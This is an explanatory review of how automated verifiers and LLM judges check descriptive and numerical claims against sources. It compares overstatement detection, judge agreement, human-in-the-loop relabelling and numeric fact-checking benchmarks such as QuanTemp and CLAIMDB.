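Exaggerations of strength, scope or cause affected only 6% of the claims, far below the rates in Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries. The models were newer and had to put a quote beside each claim, which may have kept their wording closer to the source. The two studies also used different criteria, since a change of tense alone would not normally count as an exaggeration in the second.

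Whether a source supports a claim can depend entirely on how strongly the writer words it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) shows how one hypothesis about a disease can lead to four claims:

1. An AI system proposed a mechanism that researchers can test.
2. Experiments on certain cells supported the mechanism.
3. The mechanism is a general principle of the disease.
4. The system discovered a clinically validated therapy.

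Successful cell experiments would support the first two claims but not the last two. The third might still be true, so a verifier should mark it as unverifiable rather than contradicted. The claim that exercise "guarantees" a benefit is contradicted, because its source states that results vary.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) gives its judge a separate label, "overstated", for claims whose evidence supports only a weaker or narrower version. An editor who sees that label knows to soften the sentence instead of deleting it.

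## How is a descriptive claim checked automatically?

A descriptive claim has no value to match, so a verifier has to decide whether a passage supports it. Developers use two main methods. An *entailment model* is a fairly small model trained on labelled pairs of texts to score whether the first implies the second. A general language model can do the same job if it receives the claim, the evidence and written instructions. Researchers often call a model used this way a *judge*.

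### One claim through both methods

Suppose a report on an invented company says "Harlow Tools complies with the conditions of its bank loan". The checker finds this sentence in the company's annual report: "At 31 December 2025, the group's debt was below the limit in its 2023 loan agreement."

An entailment model reads the passage and the claim together and gives a probability to each of three labels: the passage implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the probabilities are 0.62, 0.03 and 0.35. A program that accepts anything above 0.5 labels the claim supported. If the program requires 0.7, it labels the claim unverifiable, but the scores don't show what information the passage lacks.

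A language model receives the same two sentences with instructions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which applies both methods to scientific claims, uses typical instructions. The model may use only the supplied evidence. It should answer "Support" or "Contradict" if the evidence clearly supports or contradicts the claim, and "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise. It should also pay attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately".

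Those instructions don't settle the Harlow claim, because "clearly supports" depends on four choices that they leave to the model:

| Question | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which standard? | The debt limit is the condition that matters | The agreement has other conditions, such as filing accounts on time |
| Which date? | The position at the end of 2025 still holds | "Complies" means today |
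| Which part of the organisation? | The group includes Harlow Tools | The bank tests Harlow Tools alone, not the group |
| How strong a word? | A breach that the bank has forgiven doesn't count | "Complies" means no breach at all |

The claim is supported if all four questions are read generously, but unverifiable if any one is read strictly. A lookup can't settle which reading to use. The person who writes the instructions can specify the readings in advance. Otherwise they depend on the model and may change from one company to the next. An entailment model takes no instructions, so its readings depend on its training examples and the threshold.

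A language model can also report its reasons in a form that a program can test. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the model returns a verdict, a stance and confidence for each passage, and the share of the claim that the evidence covers. A program accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the model found at least one supporting passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more and reported that the evidence covers the claim. If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". For a claim about what someone said, a second model call checks whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and the time.

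These rules only test whether a judge's reply is consistent with itself. They would catch a judge that marked the Harlow claim as supported while reporting that the passage covers only one of several conditions, but not a judge that overlooked the other conditions.

### When the right topic passes for support

The Harlow passage is about the right company, the right loan and a condition in the agreement. A passage that supports a claim nearly always shares its topic, so a verifier can get many ordinary claims right by recognising the topic alone. Huang and colleagues think this is why general research agents accept so many unsupported claims when they act as verifiers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) addresses the same problem in its prompt for checking legal citations, which tells the model not to accept a citation merely because the case concerns the right area of law.

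If the explanation is correct, a small change that makes a claim too strong but leaves its topic alone should often leave the verdict alone too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, ran this test with 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage. One goes as far as the passage allows, and the other goes a little further in a single respect:

- **Relation:** an association becomes a cause.
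- **Certainty:** men "may have been" more susceptible to a historical plague becomes "were".
- **Scope:** a trial in children with prolonged seizures becomes a finding about patients in general.
- **Time:** a dated statement becomes a current one.
- **Precision:** a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for how many people one Ebola patient infects becomes 2.0.

Two research assistants independently reviewed every pair. Four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rated how well the passage supported each claim. A model fails on a pair if it rates the overstated claim at least as high as the accurate one.

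| Verifier | Pairs failed |
|---|---|
| Count of words shared with the passage | 32.8% |
| Count of names shared with the passage | 36.4% |
| Shared words, with penalties for dropped qualifiers | 23.2% |
| Language models with ordinary instructions | 47.2% |
| Language models told to judge the strength of the claim | 24.5% |

The language models scored lower than a count of shared words, partly because the scoring treats a tie as a failure. With ordinary instructions, the models could choose only full, partial or no support, so they often rated both claims the same. Counting shared words gives finer scores and therefore fewer ties.

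The topic explanation fits the failure rate of 47.2% but is incomplete, because the same models failed about half as many pairs when the prompt told them to judge strength (last row). They can often recognise an overstatement, but the ordinary question about support doesn't reliably make them look for one. Even with the better prompt, they failed 194 of 792 comparisons. The published scores imply that all but one of these failures were ties or unusable replies, so the models almost never preferred the overstated claim.

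In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured which changes language models miss. They edited one feature of a claim at a time and had three people confirm that the new version claimed more than the evidence allowed. Seven model judges rated both versions. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that harmless edits rarely changed its verdict.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
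|---|---|
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| Change only the format, style or word order | 2.9% to 8.4% |

The judges were better at detecting when a claim had been changed to cover more cases than when it had been changed to sound more certain. This weakness matters because language models often make findings sound more certain when they summarise them. The rates may understate what the judges detected, because a judge that had already rated the original claim too strong would give the changed claim the same verdict.

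Outright reversals seem easier to catch. In a test from *C2-Faith* (2026), a model replaced one step of a sound chain of reasoning with an illogical one, for instance by flipping a comparison. All three judges caught 79.8% of these errors. The judges were checking reasoning steps rather than claims with sources, so this is only a rough comparison with hedges. Removing a condition can also reverse a claim. A legal benchmark in *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) changes "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", which contradicts the court's opinion.

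A verifier that checks strictly for overstatement can also flag accurate claims. *SEVA* (2026) gives the example "The policy was implemented to reduce emissions", checked against a source that describes a regulation aimed at lowering "greenhouse gas output". Most readers would consider these the same thing, but the verifier rejected the claim because "emissions" is a broader term. Its training had rewarded naming a specific error more than accepting a claim, which made it more likely to reject claims in uncertain cases.

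### Checking a status against a record

Checking some status claims is close to a lookup because an official register lists the status. But sometimes the register has no entry, and a verifier has to decide what to do. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests this with the internet's technical standards, whose publisher records which document replaces which.

The test used 48 answers that cited a replaced document as if it were still current. Four language models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement. With a complete record as well, they caught 47 or all 48 of the errors, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old documents as in force:

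| Errors caught, of 24 | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the faulty record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the faulty record than with no record, although it still had both documents. Changing "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" helped little. The warning helped three of the models much more, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, up from none.

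When the models had only the documents, every updated document they wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer one. Of the 15 real replacements with a different title, Gemma identified 2 and Claude 7. The models may have treated similarity as a sign of replacement. That often works for technical standards, but it can fail for contracts because an amendment can look nothing like the contract it changes.

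A checker can also have a high catch rate even if it fails to compare dates. In a pilot, an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents for a date when they were still in force.

### Finding the right answer

Researchers need correct verdicts to measure a verifier, and these are hard to get for descriptive claims. In the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right on their own, even though they had published in the field of the reports they checked and had each chosen the three reports they felt most confident about.

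The researchers responded with a method called *Audit-then-Score*, which treats labels as revisable:

1. Experts label the claims on their own.
2. A verifier checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. The expert compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the verifier's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels, then repeat the process with a stronger verifier.

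The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round of review, about 86% after two and 90.9% after three. The verifier alone was right on about 73% in the first round, so the experts and the verifier did better together than either did alone. The experts corrected 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct argument and were misled on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both were wrong, and the expert never recovered the right answer.

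These figures mainly measure how well experts catch errors, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained a planted error. A person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. No comparison group reread the claims without a verifier's help, so some of the gain may have come from reading the claims twice. When experts relabelled their work on the ordinary claims about a month later, they gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time, which measures consistency rather than accuracy.

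The full benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work. The first round of labelling accounted for about two-thirds of the time spent on the test set, and later rounds took less time as disagreements became rarer.

The revised labels gave these results on the 621 test claims, which include some numeric ones:

| Verifier | Language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% |
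| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen3-32B | 72.5% |
| General research agents | GPT-4.1 | 68.3% to 69.1% |
| Older claim-by-claim checkers | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% to 58.5% |

Even the best version appears to have accepted about one in five unsupported claims, judging from its published precision, recall and accuracy. These models are all much less capable than those of late 2026.

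Some of a verifier's apparent errors are errors in the labels. SciFact, an established benchmark, marks as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it estimated, with large uncertainty, that the odds of cancer were 2.26 times as high for one rare variant. The label therefore overgeneralises from the common variants to the whole gene.

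Huang and colleagues found similar problems in ExpertQA, a collection of expert-labelled answers. Experts reviewed 30 claims where the verifier disagreed with the label, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the verifier on 28. They could use search engines and language models, which may have biased them towards the verifier's verdicts.

### Two judges, thirty papers

Two capable judges can reach different conclusions from the same written criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 reassess 30 papers that AI research agents had written and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already judged. Both models used the same instructions and integrity criteria, which include both descriptive and numeric questions.

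The judges agreed on 81.2% of the individual verdicts, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because both passed most criteria. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here κ was 0.38, which implies that the judges would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was a little over a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

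The second judge passed 12 papers on integrity and the first passed 6. Seven papers passed only with the second judge, and one passed only with the first. A modest difference in strictness can cause this gap because a paper must pass all of its roughly 18 criteria. If a judge passes each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of papers will pass them all, and at 98% about 70% will.

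Running the same judge again would not have revealed the problem, because each judge agreed with itself on at least 93% of the criteria when it assessed a paper more than once. Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't have people settle the disagreements between the judges, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain part of the disagreement. The published agreement figure doesn't separate descriptive criteria from numeric ones.

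### What improves the check?

The easiest remedy is to define each status word in the instructions before checking begins. For loans, "complies" could mean that the borrower named in the agreement met every condition in force on the date of the claim, without a waiver. The four choices in the Harlow example would then be the same for every report.

The evidence for such definitions is indirect, because Wang and colleagues tested instructions about strength, not definitions of particular words. Their short instruction to judge strength and a longer one that listed all five kinds of overstatement both failed on 24.5% of pairs. A prompt with irrelevant criteria failed on 50.9%, slightly more than the ordinary prompt. So a longer checklist isn't enough, and a definition has to address the decision that the model would otherwise get wrong.

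#### Quoting the deciding passage

A verifier can also be required to quote the words that settle the claim. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and a reader can see the evidence for the verdict. Similarly, when a legal text attributes specific words to a case, the prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* requires the model to find them on the cited page.

A genuine quotation can still fail to support a claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure called a Tribunal. Two model calls propose quotations for and against a claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. Another call then judges what each quotation establishes, without information about which side proposed it. A fixed rule determines the verdict from the accepted quotations, or gives no verdict if none are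 accepted. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was correct only 77% to 81% of the time.

#### A verdict of "partly supported"

An intermediate verdict such as "partially supported" suits descriptive claims because many of them overstate a real finding. It helps an editor, but it can make a score misleading. *InsightRAG* (2026) defines "partially supported" to include claims that overstate their source, and its "Supported" rate counts both partially and fully supported claims, so exaggerations count as successes.

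The effect can be large. In *OpenBioRQ*, the support rate for citations is either 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts.

More precise rules make the middle verdict more useful. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* must specify whether a claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds a point that isn't in the quotation. When two verdicts both seem to fit, the judge must choose the one that gives the claim less credit, which makes borderline cases more consistent but lowers the support rate.

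#### Several judges

Extra judges help less than one might expect. Pavlíček and colleagues gave several systems the same evidence on 300 real-world claims:

| Method | Correct verdicts, of 300 |
|---|---|
| One model with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One model with 27 billion parameters, from the same family | 156 |
| The smaller model asked five times, with a majority vote | 196 |
| The Tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |
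| The smaller model, with the Tribunal's verdict replacing its own where there was one | 195 |

The larger model did worse because it gave no verdict far more often and was no more accurate when it gave one. The Tribunal on its own gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. A simple vote did as well as the more elaborate combination at a similar cost.

Using a different family of models for the Tribunal's final judgement didn't make its verdicts more reliable, possibly because different models make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models which found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Their own experiment used fairly small open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest judges of late 2026.

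A second judge is still useful for showing which conclusions depend on the choice of judge. In *OpenBioRQ*, one judge marked 15.9% of citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and another marked 10.6%. Both ranked the same model worst, so that result is more trustworthy than either percentage.

Averaging the two percentages wouldn't correct them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a jury of judges with different thresholds has no fixed reference until people label some of the claims. In the two-judge comparison, for example, the counts of 6 and 12 passes are no reason to think the right number is 9.

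#### Human review

People can supply that reference, and results from Huang and colleagues suggest that people do it better by reviewing arguments than by labelling claims from scratch. They don't need to review every disagreement. In a simulation based on the same data, reviewing a random 75% of the disagreements in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 90.9% from reviewing them all. Reviewing half gave 85.3%, and a quarter gave 76.2%.

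Reviewing only the claims on which the expert and the verifier disagree misses any mistake they share. An editor with limited time should therefore also check a random sample of the claims on which they agree.

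## Are verifiers more reliable on numbers?

Published results seem to conflict. In a 2021 competition, programs caught wrong numbers much more often than wrong words. Yet the organisers of a 2026 fact-checking competition write that language models still have more trouble with numerical claims than with other claims. The tasks are very different, since the programs in the first competition had a table with the correct figures, while the second uses public claims and evidence from the web.

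### Checking against a known table

Thomson and Reiter organised the 2021 competition, the Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task, because their own method for checking computer-written basketball reports was slow and expensive. Checking one report took three people 20 to 30 minutes each and cost about $30 in total. Four teams tried to find the same mistakes more cheaply. They received 60 reports with the mistakes marked, then ran their methods on 30 new reports in which the annotators had found 622 mistakes. The teams could use the full statistics of each game.

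The best program came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University. It used fixed rules to turn the game's statistics into simple true sentences. For each sentence in the report, it then selected the true sentences closest in meaning. A language model compared these with the report and marked any errors. The team had trained this model on both the marked reports and artificial mistakes.

A team from Laval University also entered a method in which one person made the final decisions, helped by a program's suggestions.

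| Kind of mistake | Best program: mistakes caught | Best program: alarms that were right | Person with a program: mistakes caught | Person with a program: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 78% | 75% | 86% | 88% |
| Names | 75% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Words | 51% | 48% | 68% | 73% |
| Context | 0% | – | 75% | 40% |
| All mistakes | 69% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

All four automatic entries did better on numbers than on words, on both measures. So did the person with a program, which suggests that the words were harder to judge in general, not just for 2021 software. Some words, such as "led", have no exact definition, so the annotators' list of mistakes is also less certain for words.

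Of the 622 mistakes, 84 were missed by every program. Wrong cardinal numbers, such as 18, made up 33% of the 622 mistakes but only 8% of those 84. So about 3% of the wrong cardinal numbers were missed by every program, compared with about 18% of the other mistakes.

Thomson and Reiter sorted the 84 by the kind of sentence they appeared in:

| Kind of sentence | Mistakes missed | Example |
|---|---|---|
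| Simple | 27 | Buddy Hield's name beside Eric Gordon's statistics |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 | The Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" |
| "Only other" | 14 | Ben McLemore as the only other Net with ten or more points |
| Needs data from outside the game | 11 | A player's average over earlier games |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrongly described duo |

Both numbers in "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" are correct, but the verb is wrong because the quarter was a tie. A program that only looked up each number would accept the sentence, while one that also tested whether 28 is greater than 28 would reject it. The sentence about McLemore has no digits, but to verify it a checker has to look at every player's points and know which players the report has already mentioned.

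Many of the mistakes the programs missed were about quantities. The programs were good at checking a single figure against a table that contained it, but much worse at comparing or counting several figures.

### Changed numbers, with the evidence supplied

The programs of 2021 are far behind today's models. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested newer models under similarly favourable conditions. They took true claims from *QuanTemp*, the benchmark of numerical claims, changed the number to make each one false, and gave the models relevant evidence. In one example, US unemployment in February 2020 is 3.5% in the evidence but "six percent" in the changed claim.

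They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways: on ordinary claims only, and on a mixture of ordinary and changed claims.

| | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B, no extra training | Qwen3-8B, trained on ordinary claims | Qwen3-8B, trained on changed claims too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 78.1% | 86.4% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| Rejected: random wrong number | 90.1% | 87.0% | 12.5% | 99.5% |
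| Rejected: wrong number, with digits and words swapped | 86.1% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 96.3% |
| Rejected: wrong range | 93.4% | 82.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| Rejected: value inverted | 39.2% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| Rejected: number blanked out | 17.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 Pro caught most of the wrong values but did badly on the last two rows, the inverted values and the blanked-out claims. There are only 52 claims with inverted values. In the blanked-out claims, the number is replaced with "#" symbols, and Aarnes and Setty count these claims as false. That label is debatable, because a claim with its number missing is too incomplete to be false, and "unverifiable" would be a better verdict. Without the blanked-out claims, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected about 87% of the changed claims.

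The most worrying result came from the model trained only on ordinary claims, which accepted nearly all the true claims but also about nine in ten of the same claims with a wrong number. It had probably learned to recognise evidence on the right topic, the same shortcut that lets verifiers accept overstated descriptive claims. Training on changed numbers fixed this, so a verifier can be very good or very bad at numbers depending on what it has learned to compare.

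Aarnes and Setty tested only numerical claims. The closest comparison for descriptive claims is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who made the wording of claims too strong and found that model judges changed their verdicts on only 21% to 45% of them, depending on the edit. GPT-5.4 Pro's rejection rates of 86% to 93% for wrong values look far better, but they count all rejections, not just changed verdicts. It also rejected 22% of the original, true claims, so some of its rejections may have had nothing to do with the new number. Subtracting all 22 points still leaves 64% to 72%, higher than any of the figures for wording.

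This is the best recent evidence that verifiers are more reliable on numbers, but it compares different models on different claims. The changes also differ in size, since a random number is often far from the truth while a missing hedge is subtle. Smaller numerical errors can be harder to detect, as one-digit mistakes were when a model judged answers to Tambi and colleagues' Treasury questions.

### Numerical claims from the open web

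The opposite view comes from CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) state that numerical claims are harder for language models than other claims. To support this, they cite *QuanTemp* and FEVEROUS, a 2021 collection of claims based on Wikipedia.

Neither citation is strong support. *QuanTemp* cites FEVEROUS for a finding about human annotators, who found the numerical claims in FEVEROUS especially hard to check. *QuanTemp* contains only numerical claims (15,514 from 45 fact-checking organisations), so it cannot show how models do on other kinds of claims.

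What *QuanTemp* does compare is two ways of training a model. Its verdicts are true, false and conflicting, where "conflicting" covers claims that are partly right. For each verdict, the benchmark combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*Macro-F1* is the average of the three F1 scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. A model that always answers "false" scores 24 out of 100.

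On a test of numerical claims, a model trained on numerical claims scored 62.9, and one trained on a mixture of numerical and other claims scored 58.7. The result shows that training on numerical claims helps a model check them, but not that they are harder to check than other claims.

Even that advantage came only from conflicting claims, where the model trained on numerical claims scored 48.8 and the model with mixed training scored 33.8. The model with mixed training did slightly better on claims that were true or false.

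#### Why the scores are low

Later tests have also produced low scores. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, built QuanTemp++ by collecting new evidence for the *QuanTemp* claims, leaving out anything published after the claim. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* describes an entry in the 2025 competition. In 2026, the organisers gave each team several lines of reasoning about each claim, all written by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Teams had to rank them and give a verdict. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe one entry.

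| Test | What the verifier received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *QuanTemp* | Web passages found by searching for the claim | 52.5 |
| *QuanTemp* | Web passages found by searching for questions about the claim | 57.1 |
| *QuanTemp* | The fact-checkers' own explanation | 62.9 |
| QuanTemp++ | The claim alone, with no evidence | 50.7 |
| QuanTemp++ | Passages found by searching for the claim | 55.3 |
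| QuanTemp++ | Passages found with the best search queries | 58.9 |
| CheckThat! 2025, one entry | Full web documents | 42 |
| CheckThat! 2026, one entry | Lines of reasoning to choose from | 59.0 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the test claims and the models vary. All the verifiers were small. Those in the first six rows were versions of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, and those in the last two had seven or eight billion parameters.

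Poor search results explain only part of the problem. The best queries in QuanTemp++ came from the fact-checkers' published explanations, which a real checker wouldn't have. These queries raised the share of relevant passages found in the top ten results from 32% to 54%, but macro-F1 rose by less than four points and the share of correct verdicts stayed at about 66%. V and colleagues suggest that the verifiers don't handle ranges and thresholds well enough to use the better evidence.

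The verifiers may also have made little use of any evidence. A model that saw only the claim scored 50.7, so it could often guess the verdict from the wording. If the other models relied on the same clues, better passages couldn't have helped them much.

This is also partly because many of these claims are only loosely about numbers. One *QuanTemp* claim is that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The $794 figure appears in the evidence but applies to only 8 million households, and the verdict is "false". The claim has the right value but the wrong scope, which is a typical descriptive error. A program that looked for $794 in the evidence would accept it.

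*QuanTemp* also includes claims with dates, such as one that the 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song. The year is easy to check, but the claim's truth depends on whether the film inspired the title. Models scored higher on these time-related claims (61.5) than on statistical ones (53.3). This may not mean that statistical claims are harder to check, because the scores for always answering "false" imply that about 74% of the time-related claims were false, compared with 51% of the statistical ones. A model inclined to reject claims would therefore score higher on the time-related claims.

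Much of the difficulty comes from the verdict "conflicting". Sinha and Shrestha's entry scored 59.0 overall but only 12.7 for conflicting claims. That implies an average of about 82 for the other two verdicts, so the entry handled clearly true or false claims fairly well. Deciding that a claim is partly right has little to do with numbers, and is hard for descriptive claims too.

The 2025 entry had a macro-F1 of 94.5 on the claims that the team had set aside for validation, but only 42 on the official test. The team suspects that the model had learned patterns peculiar to the validation claims. The 94.5 also looks too high, because the published scores for the three verdicts average only 88. A company that tests a verifier on its own past reports could likewise overestimate how well it will work on new text.

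#### When splitting a claim helps

The results of *QuanTemp* and Sinha and Shrestha's 2026 entry seem to conflict on whether splitting claims helps. In *QuanTemp*, searching with several questions about a claim instead of the claim itself raised macro-F1 from 52.5 to 57.1, with the largest gain on comparisons, from 40.7 to 53.6. When Sinha and Shrestha split claims into at most two parts, their score fell from 59.0 to 55.8.

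The results probably differ because the splitting served different purposes. A comparison needs at least two values, often from different pages, so separate searches are more likely to find both. In the 2026 competition, the teams already had the evidence and the reasoning, so splitting could help less. During training, Sinha and Shrestha also gave each part the verdict of the whole claim. If only one part of a claim is false, this teaches the model that the true parts are false too.

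### Claims that need a calculation

A verifier that has all the right data may still need to work out the answer. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 80 real databases on subjects such as schools, crime and sport. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, far more than a language model can read at once, so the model has to write database queries, up to 20 per claim, and base its verdict on the results.

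The researchers removed simple look-ups from the benchmark. They kept only claims that require either an operation such as sorting or averaging records, or combining three or more tables. For example, one claim names the five Californian cities with the lowest school enrolment, so a model must rank every city to check it.

The test set has about 1,000 claims, divided equally between supported, contradicted and unverifiable. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%, and 17 of the 30 models scored below 55%. Most of those 17 were small open models. The false acceptance rates below follow from the published precision and recall:

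| Model | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Contradicted claims recognised | Unverifiable claims recognised | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75% | 95% | 78% | about 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 80% | 95% | 68% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 80% | 93% | 67% | about 13% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 67% | 69% | 86% | about 6% |

The best model accepted few false claims but rejected a quarter of the true ones. Many language models are instead too lenient when they judge whether a passage supports a claim. Miscalculation may explain the wrong rejections, because a wrong result will rarely match the value in a true claim. A wrong result will usually conflict with a false claim too, so the model can reach the right verdict by accident.

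Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the models' errors came mainly from deciding what to ask the database, rather than from badly written queries. About 93% of GPT-5 mini's queries ran successfully, as did 99% of Claude Haiku's. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to 36.7% without access to the database, so it wasn't answering from memory.

These results show that calculation causes errors, at least in small and medium-sized models. Theologitis and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026. Their results can't show whether numeric claims are harder to check than descriptive ones. The claim about school enrolment lists cities and gives no measured value, but checking it means comparing numbers. Some of the unverifiable claims are opinions, such as one about which city has the "most nurturing" schools. The published scores don't separate these from the rest.

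### Events and states

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) appears to provide further evidence against the idea that verifiers are more reliable on numbers. The researchers had GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM-4, write short news stories from prompts that contained a mistake or an impossible event. They extracted 1,337 claims by hand and asked both models to check them, at first without a web search.

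The claims were divided into states and events. "Aryna Sabalenka is Belarusian" describes a state. An event claim, such as the claim that the final of the 2024 Australian Open took place at Margaret Court Arena on 27 January, describes something with a time, a place and participants. Since event claims usually contain dates, more errors on events might mean that dates are hard to check.

Yao and colleagues report that the models did better on states. Their tables show that this depends on counting unanswered claims as failures. Adding up the results for both models and both sets of stories gives:

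| | State claims | Event claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, temperature 0 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| No verdict, temperature 0 | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| Wrong verdict, temperature 1 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| No verdict, temperature 1 | 17.5% | 54.1% |

The models gave wrong verdicts about equally often on numeric and descriptive claims. The rate at which they gave no verdict differed greatly between the two, but only at the higher temperature, where the researchers took a majority vote over five answers. With one answer at temperature 0, the difference almost disappeared.

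Many of the event claims also described things that never happened, such as Kobe Bryant's return to the Los Angeles Lakers four years after his death. A model without web access can't look up an event said to have happened last week. At temperature 0, GPT-4o left 56% of the false claims in its own stories unanswered, but only 11% of the true ones. If event claims were false more often than state claims, that alone could explain a gap between the two.

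Event claims also differ from numeric claims. In the Australian Open example, the date is right but the arena is wrong. Across both sets of stories, Yao and colleagues counted 1,119 errors in the claims, of which only 87 were about time. Errors about place were about four times as common. The study provides useful evidence about recent events but almost none about numbers.

An open web search can change the mistakes a verifier makes. When GPT-4o received Google results for the claims in its own stories, the share of claims without a verdict fell from 45% to 16%, but the share with a wrong verdict rose from 5% to 13%. Among true claims, wrong verdicts rose from 2% to 15%. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 10 to searches that found nothing and 27 to bad reasoning.

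In one case, the story claimed that the pianist Bruce Liu had played Chopin's first concerto in a competition final. A search result mentioned the second concerto, and GPT-4o rejected the claim. In another case, GPT-4o rejected the claim that Sabalenka was the tournament's second seed, then explained that she was ranked second and concluded that the claim was accurate.

### Looking up, calculating and finding

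One sentence can require several kinds of checking. Theologitis and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement in August 2025 that Washington, D.C., had a homicide rate of 41 per 100,000 residents, the highest that could be found in the world. A checker can look up the city's population, but to calculate the rate, they must also count the homicides in the police department's records and divide by the population. The ranking is harder to check, because they must decide which other cities to include and find comparable rates for them.

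Sorting the evidence by these three tasks shows how little of it compares numeric and descriptive claims directly:

| Task | Results on numbers or quantities | Results on descriptive claims in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a known table | 78% of wrong numbers caught, by the best program of 2021 | 51% of wrong words caught |
| Compare a value with a supplied passage | 86% to 93% of wrong values rejected, by GPT-5.4 Pro | None |
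| Calculate from many records | 82.7% of verdicts correct, by GPT-5 mini | Not reported separately |
| Find the right statistic on the web | Macro-F1 of 52 to 59 in *QuanTemp* and QuanTemp++ | None |

The apparent conflict mostly disappears when the tasks are considered separately. The evidence that numbers are easier to check comes from tests where the correct value was available. The evidence that they are harder comes mostly from public claims that professional fact-checkers thought worth investigating, with no descriptive claims for comparison. Descriptive claims might also get low scores under those conditions.

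Looking up a value isn't always clearly distinct from finding it, because a checker may have all the records and still need to identify which value belongs to the claim. The program that traces numbers in AI-written papers to their experiments had this problem. A company's annual report can pose a milder version of it, because the report may give revenue for several years and divisions.

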